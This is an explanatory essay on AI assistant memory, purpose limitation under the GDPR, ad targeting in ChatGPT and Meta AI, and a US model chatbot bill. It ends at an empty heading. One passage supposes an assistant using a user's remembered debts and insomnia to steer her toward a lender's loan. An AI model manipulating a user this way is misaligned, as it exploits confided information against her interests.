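# Should AI assistant memory be legally restricted to the purposes users shared it for?

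## What assistants remember and what purpose limitation requires

AI assistants are chat programs that run on large language models. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them for almost anything, including drafting letters, checking symptoms and planning budgets. Early versions started every conversation from scratch, but current ones have a memory, which means they can keep or infer information from earlier conversations and use it in later ones. For example, a user does not have to repeat that she is vegetarian or that her deadline has moved.

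A company that holds years of someone's questions about health, money and relationships can also use them to choose advertisements, and some companies now do. Under the purpose limitation rule in European data protection law, an organisation that collects personal data must specify what it wants the data for and may not then use them in a way incompatible with that purpose. People disagree about whether the law should hold assistant memory to such a limit, and how strictly. Supporters of a strict limit point to how much people confide in these programs. Critics reply that an assistant is useful largely because facts move from one task to another, and some would rather regulate manipulation or how long companies keep data.

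Ana, an invented user, wants help from an assistant with a letter asking her landlord for more time to pay the rent. She explains that she needs it because she and her husband have separated. A week later she asks the assistant to shorten the letter and apologises for being muddled, saying she has insomnia and has hardly slept for a month. A few days after that, she asks for a monthly budget and lists her debts. She never tells the assistant to remember any of this.

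### How memory works

The language model underneath the assistant retains nothing about Ana. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, calls such models "stateless", meaning that they keep no trace of an exchange after producing an answer. The application around the model stores the information about her. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, compares this kind of long-term memory to a filing cabinet. When Ana sends a message, the application assembles a longer text, which can contain the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and whatever stored information about her looks relevant. The model processes all of this before it answers, but Ana sees only her own message and the reply.

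Assistant memory began with facts that users asked to have saved. OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* dates ChatGPT's memory to April 2024, when a user could write "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July" and ChatGPT would carry the fact into later chats.

Assistants also save facts that users didn't ask them to save. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* defines saved memories as details the user explicitly asks ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT saves as useful context. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude files information under topics during a conversation, with or without an instruction. Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* says that Gemini's memory of key details and preferences is on by default.

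Summaries go further than single facts. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that reviews many conversations and writes a running account of the user. In Ana's case, the account might record that she has recently separated, is behind with the rent and sleeps badly. The process also updates the account over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The June 2026 version is meant to supply memory for all ChatGPT users, including free users. Anthropic has moved the other way, replacing the summary Claude used to produce every 24 hours with a set of short topic files that the user can open one by one. The speed of these changes is a reason to be wary of any legal rule that assumes a particular design.

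The last step is retrieval, a search that selects which stored items to give the model. Software converts each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the new message, and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest, even if the wording differs. If Ana asks how to deal with a call from the letting agency, the search may bring up the letter, and the separation with it. ChatGPT can also draw on material from outside its chats, through connected apps such as Gmail, and Google's help page for Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature lists Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube history among the sources a user can connect.

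Some systems also build a model of the user. Sampson and Bogen describe how a second AI model can compress a person's behaviour into a string of numbers that represents her habits and likely preferences, much as advertising systems do. They warn that it can be difficult to work out which characteristics the numbers capture, let alone show them to the user or let her change them.

Ana can inspect part of what the assistant holds. ChatGPT offers a memory summary and, under some answers, a list of sources, though OpenAI cautions that either may be incomplete. Deleting the conversation about the letter doesn't delete a memory saved from it, so to remove the information she has to delete both, along with any copy in her files or connected apps. OpenAI may still keep logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often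 but doesn't delete the source. Claude also keeps a memory after the chat it came from is deleted.

The companies differ on sensitive subjects. By default, Claude does not remember information about topics such as health, religion or politics. Users can switch this on, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a harmless reason to do so, which is that the assistant can remember a gluten allergy when it suggests recipes. Claude does not store some items, including government identity numbers and criminal history, even if the user asks. Claude's default settings should therefore keep Ana's insomnia out of memory. It is less clear whether they would exclude her debts and her separation, since neither is among Anthropic's examples. OpenAI tells users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it.

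### What the stored memories contain

Outsiders seldom see what ends up in these stores. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the EU's data protection regulation, which lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Eighty ChatGPT users from the survey platform Prolific requested their data and donated the files. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. ChatGPT wrote its memories by calling an internal tool, and each call left a trace in the exported file, so the researchers could match a memory to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 people. In the conversations that produced any memories, about one message in eleven led to one.

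Only 84 of the 2,050 memories, or 4 percent, followed a request, and ChatGPT added the rest on its own. The researchers detected requests by searching for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "save", which would miss someone who wrote "from now on, call me Ana". The true share is therefore probably somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher for requests to account for most memories. In its history of the feature, OpenAI stresses that saved memories relied on strong cues, and gives an instruction to remember as the example. Yet 40 of the 65 people with memories in the donated files had never given such an instruction.

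Dash and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the legal definitions of personal data and of the specially protected kinds, and had it label every entry. They also looked for psychological content, meaning any reference to what a person wants, intends, feels, believes, knows or perceives.

| Content | Share of memories | Share of participants with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
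| Specially protected data (health, religion and so on) | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological content | 52% | 97% |

Specially protected facts are rare among the entries, but more than half the people had at least one stored, and 35 percent had something stored about their health. OpenAI's stated policy at the time was that ChatGPT would not store sensitive information unless the user asked.

These figures are rough. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88 percent of the time and with GPT-4o only 74 percent of the time. The 28 percent figure is also almost certainly too low legally, because the law covers any information that relates to an identifiable person, and nearly everything in a named user's memory does. The researchers and the model agreed more often on the psychological labels, at 93 percent, but that category is very broad. Nearly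 three quarters of its entries record desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. The category covers both a user who feels lonely despite having friends and family and a user who compares their hair to a basket of bananas.

Most of the memories were accurate. GPT-4o, this time acting as judge, rated 77 percent as something the user had said outright or a fair paraphrase, 14 percent as logical inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. One participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That assumption is harmless, but storing a similar assumption as a "fact" about a user's finances after a question about bankruptcy could do harm.

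The sample is small, almost entirely American and European, and nearly three quarters male. It also comes from the older system of separately saved facts, to which OpenAI has since added background summaries. One experiment gives a hint of what wider collection might do. The researchers had open-source models imitate ChatGPT's memory writer and ran them on users' queries in general, including the many that had produced no memory. The share of entries with personal data rose modestly, from 28 percent to between 32 and 35 percent, but there were several times as many entries.

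### The rule and where it comes from

Purpose limitation dates from the mainframe era. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which proposed a short code of fair information practices for organisations that keep computer files on people. Under one of these practices, people must have a way to stop an organisation that obtained information for one purpose from using it for another without their consent. According to the IT Law Wiki, a revised version of the code became part of the privacy guidelines that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted on 23 September 1980. *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century* (2022) describes those guidelines as the foundation of most national data protection laws.

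The guidelines divide purpose limitation into two rules, and the revised text, OECD (2013), keeps both. First, an organisation should specify its purposes no later than when it collects the data, and afterwards keep to those purposes or to others "not incompatible" with them. Second, it should not use or disclose the data for anything else unless the person consents or the law authorises it. The consent exception matters a great deal for assistants because a company can ask for consent with a single button.

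The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, turned the principle into directly binding law. Article 5(1)(b) requires that personal data be "collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", so a company must specify its purposes before it collects anything. After collection, the data may not be "further processed in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". The law allows new uses that are compatible with the original purposes, judged by a test of several factors, and makes special allowance for public archives, research and statistics.

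Naming a purpose matters because almost every other duty in the regulation refers back to it, as the German lawyer Thomas Helbing points out in *Purpose Limitation (Article 5(1)(b) GDPR)*. Nobody can judge whether a company needs to keep Ana's debts on file, or what it has to tell her about them, without knowing what the file is for.

Four other terms recur in the dispute. A legal basis is one of the grounds in Article 6 that make it lawful to use personal data. For assistants, the relevant grounds are usually consent, the performance of a contract with the user, and legitimate interests. The last lets a company use data without consent when the person's rights do not override the company's interest. Consent means agreement that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the law sets conditions for each of these requirements. Special-category data, such as data on health, religion,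 political opinions and sexual orientation, have stricter protection under Article 9, and a company may not use them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates a person's traits, interests or likely behaviour.

Ana's insomnia is health data, so it gets the stricter protection. Her debts and her separation ordinarily do not, though many people would rather discuss their sleep with a stranger than their bank balance. If the software infers from several conversations that she is under financial strain, it has profiled her, whether or not she ever said so.

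The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to EU digital law, would change the wording of Article 5(1)(b), as the law firm Kennedys explains in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. On 21 October 2026, the member states' governments agreed only on their negotiating position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), so the 2016 text still applies.

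### Three kinds of repurposing

Repurposing means using data for a purpose other than the one the person shared it for. This can happen in several ways with assistants, and a rule that stops one may not stop the others.

The most familiar secondary use is choosing advertisements. Facebook's privacy policy has covered conversations with Meta's AI since December 2025, and Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, lists the prompts, responses, requested actions and feedback that the company collects from them. On such a service, Ana might see an advertisement for a debt consolidation loan in her feed. She may dislike it, but she can at least tell that it is an advertisement.

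She would find it harder to notice if the assistant used what it knew to persuade her. Suppose that, while helping with her budget, it recommends the loan and dwells on how much better she will sleep once the bills are in one place. No data have left the system and no banner has appeared. Dash and colleagues contrast assistants with older platforms, which pass content between its makers and consumers. An assistant takes part in the conversation, and can craft the argument and frame the choice. It uses the same retrieval to write a good letter and to make a good pitch, so the difference lies in whose interest the answer serves, which is hard to tell from the data flow.

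Companies can also train new models on the conversations or pass them to other firms, which are separate risks. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns this off. According to Naidu, Facebook's policy allows sharing with integrated partners.

Training does not single Ana out, though her words help shape a product for strangers. Passing her data on, however, gives her personal details to a company with its own purposes, and deleting them in her assistant may not delete that company's copy.

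One product can treat advertising and model training differently. Meta's Muse, launched in September 2026, is an agent, a program that carries out tasks such as bookings and purchases for its user. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, Meta says it keeps Muse conversations away from its advertising systems, but users have to opt out if they do not want their interactions to train its models.

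### What Ana shared each fact for

Ana mentioned the separation to explain why she needed more time to pay the rent. She listed the debts to get a budget. She mentioned the insomnia as an apology. It wasn't relevant to any task, and its purpose, if it had one, ended as soon as she typed it.

On a strict reading, the assistant should use each fact only for the purpose she shared it for. Suppose the landlord refuses, and she asks for help with a reply. She would surely want the assistant to remember the separation, and she might well be glad if it used her debts to work out an instalment she could afford, although she gave those figures for something else. A week later she asks for a cover letter for a job, and any hint of the separation would be unwelcome. If she plans a weekend away and the assistant suggests a quiet room because she sleeps badly, she may find it thoughtful or unsettling,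 but she has never said which and may not know until it happens.

Most services avoid this problem because they are narrow. Ana gives a pharmacist information for her prescription and a bank information for her account. An all-purpose assistant fills the roles of pharmacist, bank and friend, sometimes within one conversation, and its makers advertise using information across those roles as a benefit. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that the agent can make suggestions unprompted and act on details a person mentioned only once.

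Article 5(1)(b) limits use of the data by the purpose the company specified when it collected the data, not the purpose Ana had in mind. For memory, the specified purpose is typically something like personalising responses. If a purpose that broad is specific enough to be valid, it covers the cover letter that alludes to her separation. It arguably also covers the sympathetic case for the loan, but the advertisement in her feed probably needs a separate justification. A limit based on the purposes users had in mind would be stricter than the current rule, and someone would have to work out what those purposes were.

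Memory systems make that harder by mixing facts together. One entry in the donated files recorded that a user relied on ChatGPT's advice because of limited access to doctors and a lack of money, which puts health and finances in one sentence. A background summary of Ana's month could do the same, without noting that she mentioned her debts while making a budget and her insomnia while writing an apology. Projects help a little. Claude gives each project a separate memory, and ChatGPT has a project-only setting that keeps conversations inside a project from informing those outside it. But Ana would have had to set up a project before she began, and her insomnia would be stored with the letter to her landlord because she brought it up while shortening that letter.

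## How conversations and memory are used to choose advertisements today

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. The test covered logged-in adults in the United States on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI then added eight countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Brazil, and expanded to 31 European markets in late August. By then, tens of thousands of marketers had advertised on the service, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). Go costs $8 a month in the United States. Subscribers to Plus, which costs $20, and to the more expensive plans do not see ads.

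Two months earlier, Meta had started using people's conversations with its assistant to help decide what they see in their Facebook and Instagram feeds, whereas OpenAI puts the ad underneath the conversation.

Both companies' systems can use what a person has told an assistant, to different degrees. Contextual advertising uses only what is on the screen now, such as the current chat, while personalised advertising also uses stored information about the person, including the assistant's memory.

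### How ChatGPT selects an ad

Suppose Ana, who uses ChatGPT's free plan in the United States, asks it for a monthly budget. A labelled ad from a lender may appear below the answer. The lender has given OpenAI the ad, a link to its website and "context hints" describing conversations where the ad might be relevant. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) tested the system for the news site 404 Media by buying two ads, with hints that described people asking about privacy, ChatGPT's own privacy or current technology. OpenAI tells advertisers that hints guide the matching but are not exact rules. Advertisers can also choose where their ads run, in some cases down to a postal code (OpenAI, *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads*).

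OpenAI's software compares all this with the topic and apparent intent of Ana's conversation. If several ads fit, it weighs their relevance and each advertiser's bid. OpenAI had mentioned only relevance in its launch post.

Ana could see the lender's ad because of the budget conversation alone. With personalisation on, the software can also use her past chats, her memories and her reactions to earlier ads, so she might see the ad a month later while planning a weekend away. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* calls this extra material "select signals from your broader ChatGPT experience". The company doesn't explain which memories it uses or how much weight it gives them. It keeps a list of topics for each user, and Ana can view hers in her settings, along with the ads she has seen.

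OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The ad software runs separately from the chat model, and by default the model cannot see which ad appears under its reply. If that separation holds, the influence runs only from Ana's conversation to the ad. Clicking on or hiding an ad does not create a memory, but if she asks ChatGPT about an ad, later chats can refer to that exchange.

### What the settings control

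Ana has two switches that control how OpenAI chooses her ads. If she turns off "Personalize ads", she will still see ads, but OpenAI will choose them based on the current conversation and basic details such as her general location and language. If she turns off only "Past chats and memory", OpenAI will stop using her earlier conversations and memories for ads, but other personalisation will stay on.

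Turning off only the second switch may not stop memories from influencing ads. For users with personalised ads, OpenAI lists the current conversation as a signal, "including personalized model responses". Suppose Ana turns off only that switch. ChatGPT can still remember her debts and mention them in an answer about the weekend away, and the ad software could then use that answer to choose an ad. OpenAI does not address this case. Turning off ad personalisation altogether appears to prevent this, because OpenAI lists personalised responses as a signal only when that setting is on.

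Both switches are probably on by default in the United States. OpenAI doesn't state the default on its help page, but a screenshot there shows both enabled. The blog post *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026), on Intelligibberish, also reports that users have to find the setting and turn it off, though the blog is a weak source.

Ana can also delete her advertising data, which clears the list of topics and her ad history. OpenAI then stops using that data for ads and removes it from its servers within 30 days. Her chats remain, though, and OpenAI doesn't rule out drawing new topics from them. To avoid ads without paying, she can use a Temporary Chat, which doesn't use memory or show ads, or switch her account to an ads-free version of the Free plan. That version allows fewer messages and may exclude tools such as image generation. Go subscribers would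 have to give up their subscription to switch to it.

### Selling, showing and using conversations

OpenAI promises that it never sells users' data to advertisers and that advertisers cannot see chats, chat histories or memories. The company can keep both promises and still use people's conversations to choose which ads they see.

Under the system OpenAI describes, the lender says what sort of conversation it is interested in, OpenAI looks for a match in its own records, and the lender pays for the ad. The lender does not get Ana's conversations. It would get a copy to keep if OpenAI sold them, and it could read about her separation if OpenAI showed them to advertisers, even if no money changed hands for the data. OpenAI still uses her conversations to earn money from a business she never contacted.

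Keeping the data in-house protects Ana from some harms. For example, the lender cannot look up her debts in ChatGPT before it decides what interest rate to offer. But purpose limitation covers how a company uses personal data as well as who receives it, so a promise not to share conversations does not address the objection that Ana wanted a budget, not a loan.

Advertisers receive totals, such as how many people viewed or clicked on an ad. But if the lender aims an ad at conversations about rent arrears and Ana follows the link, the lender can guess what she was talking about without having read any of it.

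Advertisers also send information to OpenAI. An advertiser can upload a list of customers' email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, and OpenAI checks which of them belong to ChatGPT users. The advertiser can then limit a campaign to those people, exclude them from it, or raise its bid by up to ten times when one of them is using ChatGPT. An advertiser can target people on a list only if at least 25,000 of them match, and OpenAI does not tell the advertiser who they are. Cox reports that OpenAI deletes the uploaded files, usually within 24 hours. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) adds that the company may receive information from advertisers about what people buy.

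OpenAI shares some user data to advertise its own products. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that the company turned on marketing cookies by default for free users in the United States, and that it passes details such as cookie identifiers and email addresses to partners so it can promote its products on sites such as Instagram. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company does not share the content of chats in this way. Users can turn off this sharing in a privacy setting separate from the one for ads inside ChatGPT.

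Chat content can also leave a service through trackers, other companies' code that runs on a web page. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes research by IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, which found such transfers at six of the nine chatbots it examined. About 81 percent of the third-party services were still active after users rejected cookies. When people shared a conversation from Grok, xAI's assistant, the shared page sent a screenshot to TikTok. Even a title can reveal private details, since an assistant might well call Ana's first conversation "Letter about late rent after separation".

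### Ads near sensitive topics

OpenAI does not allow ads near sensitive topics such as personal health, mental health and politics. If Ana asked ChatGPT how to treat her insomnia, she should not see an ad under the answer. OpenAI also bars political advertising and does not show ads to accounts it believes belong to people under 18.

OpenAI's rule concerns where ads appear. As worded, it would not stop the company from using a memory of a user's insomnia to choose a mattress ad in a later conversation about furniture. OpenAI states in its US privacy policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. That might rule out the mattress ad, but the statement is general and OpenAI does not explain how it applies to advertising.

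Her debts and her separation have less protection. Neither is among OpenAI's examples, and financial companies can advertise on ChatGPT if they meet its eligibility criteria. A lender's ad could appear beneath her budget without breaking the rules, even though her debts may be the subject she least wants advertisers to profit from.

### The three options in Europe

European users got a different system. OpenAI emailed them on 15 August to say that ads would arrive later that month and would not be personalised at first, according to PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing trade publication. OpenAI said it would ask each user to opt in before personalising any ads.

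OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, sets out three options for people on the Free and Go plans:

- **Personalised ads.** OpenAI uses past chats, the person's reactions to earlier ads and information from advertisers, as well as the current chat. Its legal basis is consent, which the user can withdraw.
- **Generic ads.** OpenAI uses the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. Its legal basis is legitimate interests. People who refuse personalised ads and don't choose an ad-free option get these.
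- **No ads.** The user stays on the Free plan without paying but accepts additional limits, such as fewer messages.

"Generic" is a slightly misleading name, because an ad chosen this way can still be based on the debts that Ana has just typed in. It should not be based on her letter from two weeks earlier. The policy thus requires permission to use the stored record of past conversations, but not the conversation in progress. People disagree about whether users can freely consent when the ad-free alternative is a reduced service.

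Personalised ads had still not reached most of Europe by the autumn. OpenAI's guide *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, updated in October, advises advertisers not to use customer lists in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland "while ads personalization is unavailable there". So for people in those countries, the first option existed in the privacy policy but not yet in the product. The restriction does not mention the United Kingdom, which the privacy policy also covers.

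Purpose limitation depends on what a company specified when it collected the data, so the timing of the policy matters. PPC Land examined OpenAI's European policies from November 2024, February 2026 and June 2026 and found no mention of advertising in any of them. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* reports that the June version already allowed personalised ads. Either way, OpenAI collected several years of European conversations before it listed advertising among its purposes. If it starts to personalise ads in Europe, it could use Ana's old chats to help choose them, but only if she consents.

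### Meta's use of AI chats

Meta gives users less choice. In October 2025, it announced that from 16 December it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise advertisements and other content (Meta, 2025). It began notifying users on 7 October. More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month at the time.

Meta's policy covers voice and text conversations with Meta AI, which is available in Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and the company's smart glasses, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Meta adds these conversations to the signals it already collected, such as posts, likes and the pages a person follows, according to PPC Land. When an ad appears in Ana's feed days later, it is harder for her to connect it with the conversation behind it.

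Users can adjust their advertising preferences, but they cannot opt out of having their chats with Meta AI used for personalisation, according to Techyes' *Meta ai chats personalized advertising*. The only sure way to keep a subject out of the system is therefore not to raise it with Meta AI. If someone has linked their WhatsApp and Instagram accounts, what they tell Meta AI on WhatsApp can affect the ads they see on Instagram. Meta said its treatment of encrypted conversations would not change.

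Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people ads. This list closely follows the special categories in the GDPR, so it covers Ana's insomnia but not her debts or her separation. Unlike OpenAI's limit, which restricts where an ad can appear, Meta's restricts which conversations the company can use.

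At launch, the policy did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, all of which have strict data protection laws. Meta says the policy also does not cover conversations with Muse.

### Other companies

AI companies disagree about whether to put ads in chats at all, as Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) noted on the day of OpenAI's launch. A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude would stay ad-free and that advertisers would not influence its answers. This is a company commitment, not a legal obligation, and Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it had to reconsider.

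Other large providers had already introduced or announced ads. Microsoft began placing them in its Bing chatbot, now Copilot, in 2023, and Amazon added them to its shopping assistant, Rufus, in 2024. In 2025 Google announced ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and Musk told advertisers they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. These ads do not necessarily use memory, because the question a person has just asked may be enough to choose one.

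The table compares the arrangements for which the companies have described the use of conversations, along with Claude.

| Service | Uses the current chat for ads | Uses past chats for ads | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with personalised ads (not yet in the EEA or Switzerland) | Yes | Yes, unless switched off | Turn off personalisation or go ad-free |
| ChatGPT with generic or non-personalised ads | Yes | No | Go ad-free, by paying or accepting limits |
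| ChatGPT without ads | No | No | Already ad-free |
| Meta AI, outside the regions excluded at launch | Yes, for ads across Meta's apps | Yes | Adjust ad preferences, but not opt out |
| Claude | No | No | Nothing needed, since it has no ads |

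## The case for banning the reuse of conversations

In the United States, AI companies largely decide for themselves how much to use people's conversations for advertising, and they can change their policies. Some privacy and consumer groups want legislators to ban companies from choosing advertisements based on what people tell an assistant, even if the user agrees. The case for such a ban draws on a theory of what privacy is and on an observation about why people confide in professionals.

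### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory, which she calls contextual integrity, in a 2004 law review article and then in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. People often share information without minding, as long as it moves in ways that fit the setting in which they shared it, so she doesn't equate privacy with secrecy. A patient expects her doctor to send test results to a specialist, but would be outraged if the doctor sent them to her employer.

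Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality or sale. Every setting has norms about which combinations of these are acceptable. Nissenbaum presumes that a new practice that breaks those norms is wrong, unless its defenders show that it serves the aims of the setting better than the old practice did.

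Suppose OpenAI uses the debts Ana listed for her budget to choose a lender's ad. Under the theory, this is a new flow of information even though the figures never leave the company's servers, because a flow depends on the role in which someone receives the information. Ana gave the figures to OpenAI as her helper, and OpenAI then used them as a seller of advertising space.

The theory is harder to apply to assistants than to doctors, because norms take time to form and ChatGPT is only four years old. In a 2011 essay on privacy online, Nissenbaum suggested applying the norms of the older activities that an online service supports. Assistants support several such activities, and their norms differ. Asking about insomnia is like talking to a nurse, and planning a budget is like seeing a debt adviser. Most people would be alarmed to learn that a lender was paying their nurse or debt adviser to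 bring up loans. But asking an assistant a question is also like using a search engine, and people have tolerated ads beside search results for decades. Much of the disagreement depends on which comparison people find more natural.

### Why people confide in professionals

The argument from confidants depends less on custom. People tell doctors and lawyers embarrassing or incriminating things because they expect the professional to use the information only to help them. If they lost that expectation, they would say less and get worse help.

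The US Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). A police officer had shot a man dead and then gone to counselling, and lawyers for the man's family wanted the therapist's notes. The Court protected the notes, reasoning that without protection patients would not say such things, so forcing disclosure would yield little evidence. The same could happen with advertising. If Ana expects that anything she mentions may determine which ads she sees, she may leave some debts out of her budget. She then gets a worse budget, and the lender has less information for targeting its ads.

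One objection is that people already confide in assistants without this protection. The memories that Dash and colleagues collected, for example, include health details. Supporters of a ban can reply that many users don't know what companies do with their conversations, and may confide less once they find out. This is plausible, but ads in ChatGPT are too new for anyone to be confident about it.

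The professional rules are also less absolute than the argument suggests. Under US health privacy rules, a hospital can use a patient's records for marketing if the patient signs an authorisation, though it generally cannot make treatment depend on the signature. Lawyers can also use a client's information in otherwise prohibited ways if the client gives informed consent. The comparison therefore supports a strong default against reuse and strict requirements for consent. To justify a ban that users cannot waive, supporters also have to argue that consent works less well for assistants. They might point out that an AI company can ask hundreds of millions of people for consent and keep adjusting the wording until most of them agree.

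### What the People-First bill would forbid

In January 2026, three US advocacy groups published a model bill, a draft law for legislatures to adopt, that takes this position on advertising. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) wrote *People-First Chatbot Bill* for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. The bill covers all chatbots and users of every age. Much of it concerns other matters, such as liability for injuries, but its privacy clauses would change what companies can do with conversations.

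The advertising clause prohibits a company from processing a user's chat log to decide whether to show an ad, to choose what to advertise, or to customise the ad or its presentation. OpenAI could not show Ana an ad because of her budget, pick a loan because she mentioned debts, or reword the lender's pitch to dwell on sleepless nights. The clause has no exception for consent. The drafters define consent in detail and rely on it in other clauses, so they probably omitted the exception on purpose.

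With this approach, no one has to work out why Ana shared each fact, which is a difficult part of applying purpose limits. A court would only have to decide whether the company had used the conversation to advertise, not whether she had mentioned her insomnia for the letter to her landlord. But the clause does not restrict other kinds of repurposing, so the assistant could still allude to her separation in a cover letter.

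The limit on profiling comes closer to protecting the purpose the user had in mind. The January version defines profiling as processing data to classify someone's personality and behaviour. A company may not do this, or use the resulting classification, "beyond what is necessary to fulfill an express request". If Ana asks for a budget, the assistant can work out that she overspends at weekends, because it needs to know that to make the budget. It cannot label her an impulsive spender and use the label when she later asks about something else. The GDPR, by contrast, starts from the purpose the company specified.

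The drafters do not define "express request". If Ana told an assistant to learn everything about her and anticipate what she needs, a company could argue that she had requested almost any profile. But if an agent makes suggestions unprompted, as Meta's Muse does, the company might have no request to cite.

Another clause covers personal data that the user didn't give the chatbot, such as her emails or browsing history. The company could use this data to shape an answer only if the user had consented and an express request required it. The bill's definition of personal data includes inferences, so the clause also appears to cover the assistant's own conclusions about Ana. The assistant could still remember and use her actual words from earlier conversations, but it would need her consent and an express request that required it before using a background summary that added guesses about her.

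The bill treats model training more leniently than advertising. Companies could not train on minors' conversations, but they could train on adults' conversations with consent. They would have to ask for consent in a separate, plain-language notice, and refusing would have to be at least as prominent as agreeing and take no more steps. Silence, continued use and acceptance of general terms would not count as consent. OpenAI's current opt-out would not meet this standard. Companies also could not deny service, raise prices or lower quality for people who refused. This part of the bill resembles the hospital rule more closely than the advertising ban does.

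Users could sue to enforce the privacy clauses themselves. A user who won could receive $5,000 per violation or her actual losses, whichever was greater, and a court could add punitive damages for reckless and knowing violations. The fixed sum matters because few people could prove that an unwanted ad had cost them money. If a company unlawfully targeted one ad at each of 100,000 users, and all of them sued and won, it would owe at least $500 million.

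The draft also declares any violation of these clauses an "injury in fact", the harm a person must show before a US federal court will hear a case. That may not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a breach of a statute is not automatically a concrete harm. State courts have their own rules on who can sue.

### Problems in the drafting

The bill defines a chat log as anything the user provides, anything the chatbot generates, and any record of either. This includes the message Ana has just sent, so the ban covers contextual as well as personalised advertising. It would rule out even the generic ads that OpenAI shows in Europe.

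A ban limited to stored conversations would allow the lender's ad to appear as soon as Ana typed in her debts. It would also let old memories reach the ad software through the assistant's new answers, which the model bill prevents by including those answers in the log. Someone whose main worry is memory might still think a wider ban goes too far, since an ad for suitcases beside a question about packing doesn't require a file on anyone.

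Read literally, the ban on using a chat log to decide whether to show an ad would also make it illegal to use the log to withhold one. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about health, which its software can identify only by examining them. The definition of profiling exempts safety work, but the advertising clause does not. A company could still sell ads chosen by location or time of day, but it could not hold one back because the user was writing about suicide. Legislators could fix this by letting companies read a conversation in order to withhold an ad.

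The clause may be too narrow elsewhere. It restricts the use of chat logs, so an advertiser could probably still upload a list of customers' email addresses and have the company show them ads.

The clause also does not clearly cover some memories. A saved note that Ana and her partner have separated records something she typed, so it counts as part of the chat log. An inference that she is short of money is harder to classify. A company might argue that it drew the inference lawfully, to give her better answers, and later used only that inference, not the chat log, to choose an ad. The profiling clause might cover some of these uses, but an advertising ban that expressly covered data derived from conversations would be safer.

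The largest gap concerns a company's own products, because the bill counts something as an advertisement only if the company displays it in exchange for money or something else of value, such as data, from the brand concerned. If the lender pays OpenAI to have ChatGPT recommend its loan, the recommendation is an advertisement, just as a paid banner below the answer would be.

If OpenAI promotes its own subscription, however, nobody else pays for the promotion, so it appears to fall outside the definition. The company could use Ana's conversations to work out when she is most likely to upgrade. A company that also sold phones or owned a bank could promote those in the same way. The limit on profiling would help if the pitch relied on a classification of her personality, but not if it relied on a plain fact such as her approaching deadline. Since many AI companies sell other things, this could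 become a serious loophole.

The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), which protects only minors, has broader wording. It would prohibit companies from configuring a chatbot to "advertise" to someone they know is a minor, and it does not limit the word to paid promotion, so self-promotion would probably count. A separate provision prohibits recommendations materially affected by a financial connection with the seller. The reason for covering the chatbot's answers, according to the senators' findings, is that ads could be woven into them and would be much harder to recognise than ordinary online ads.

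### How the bill has changed

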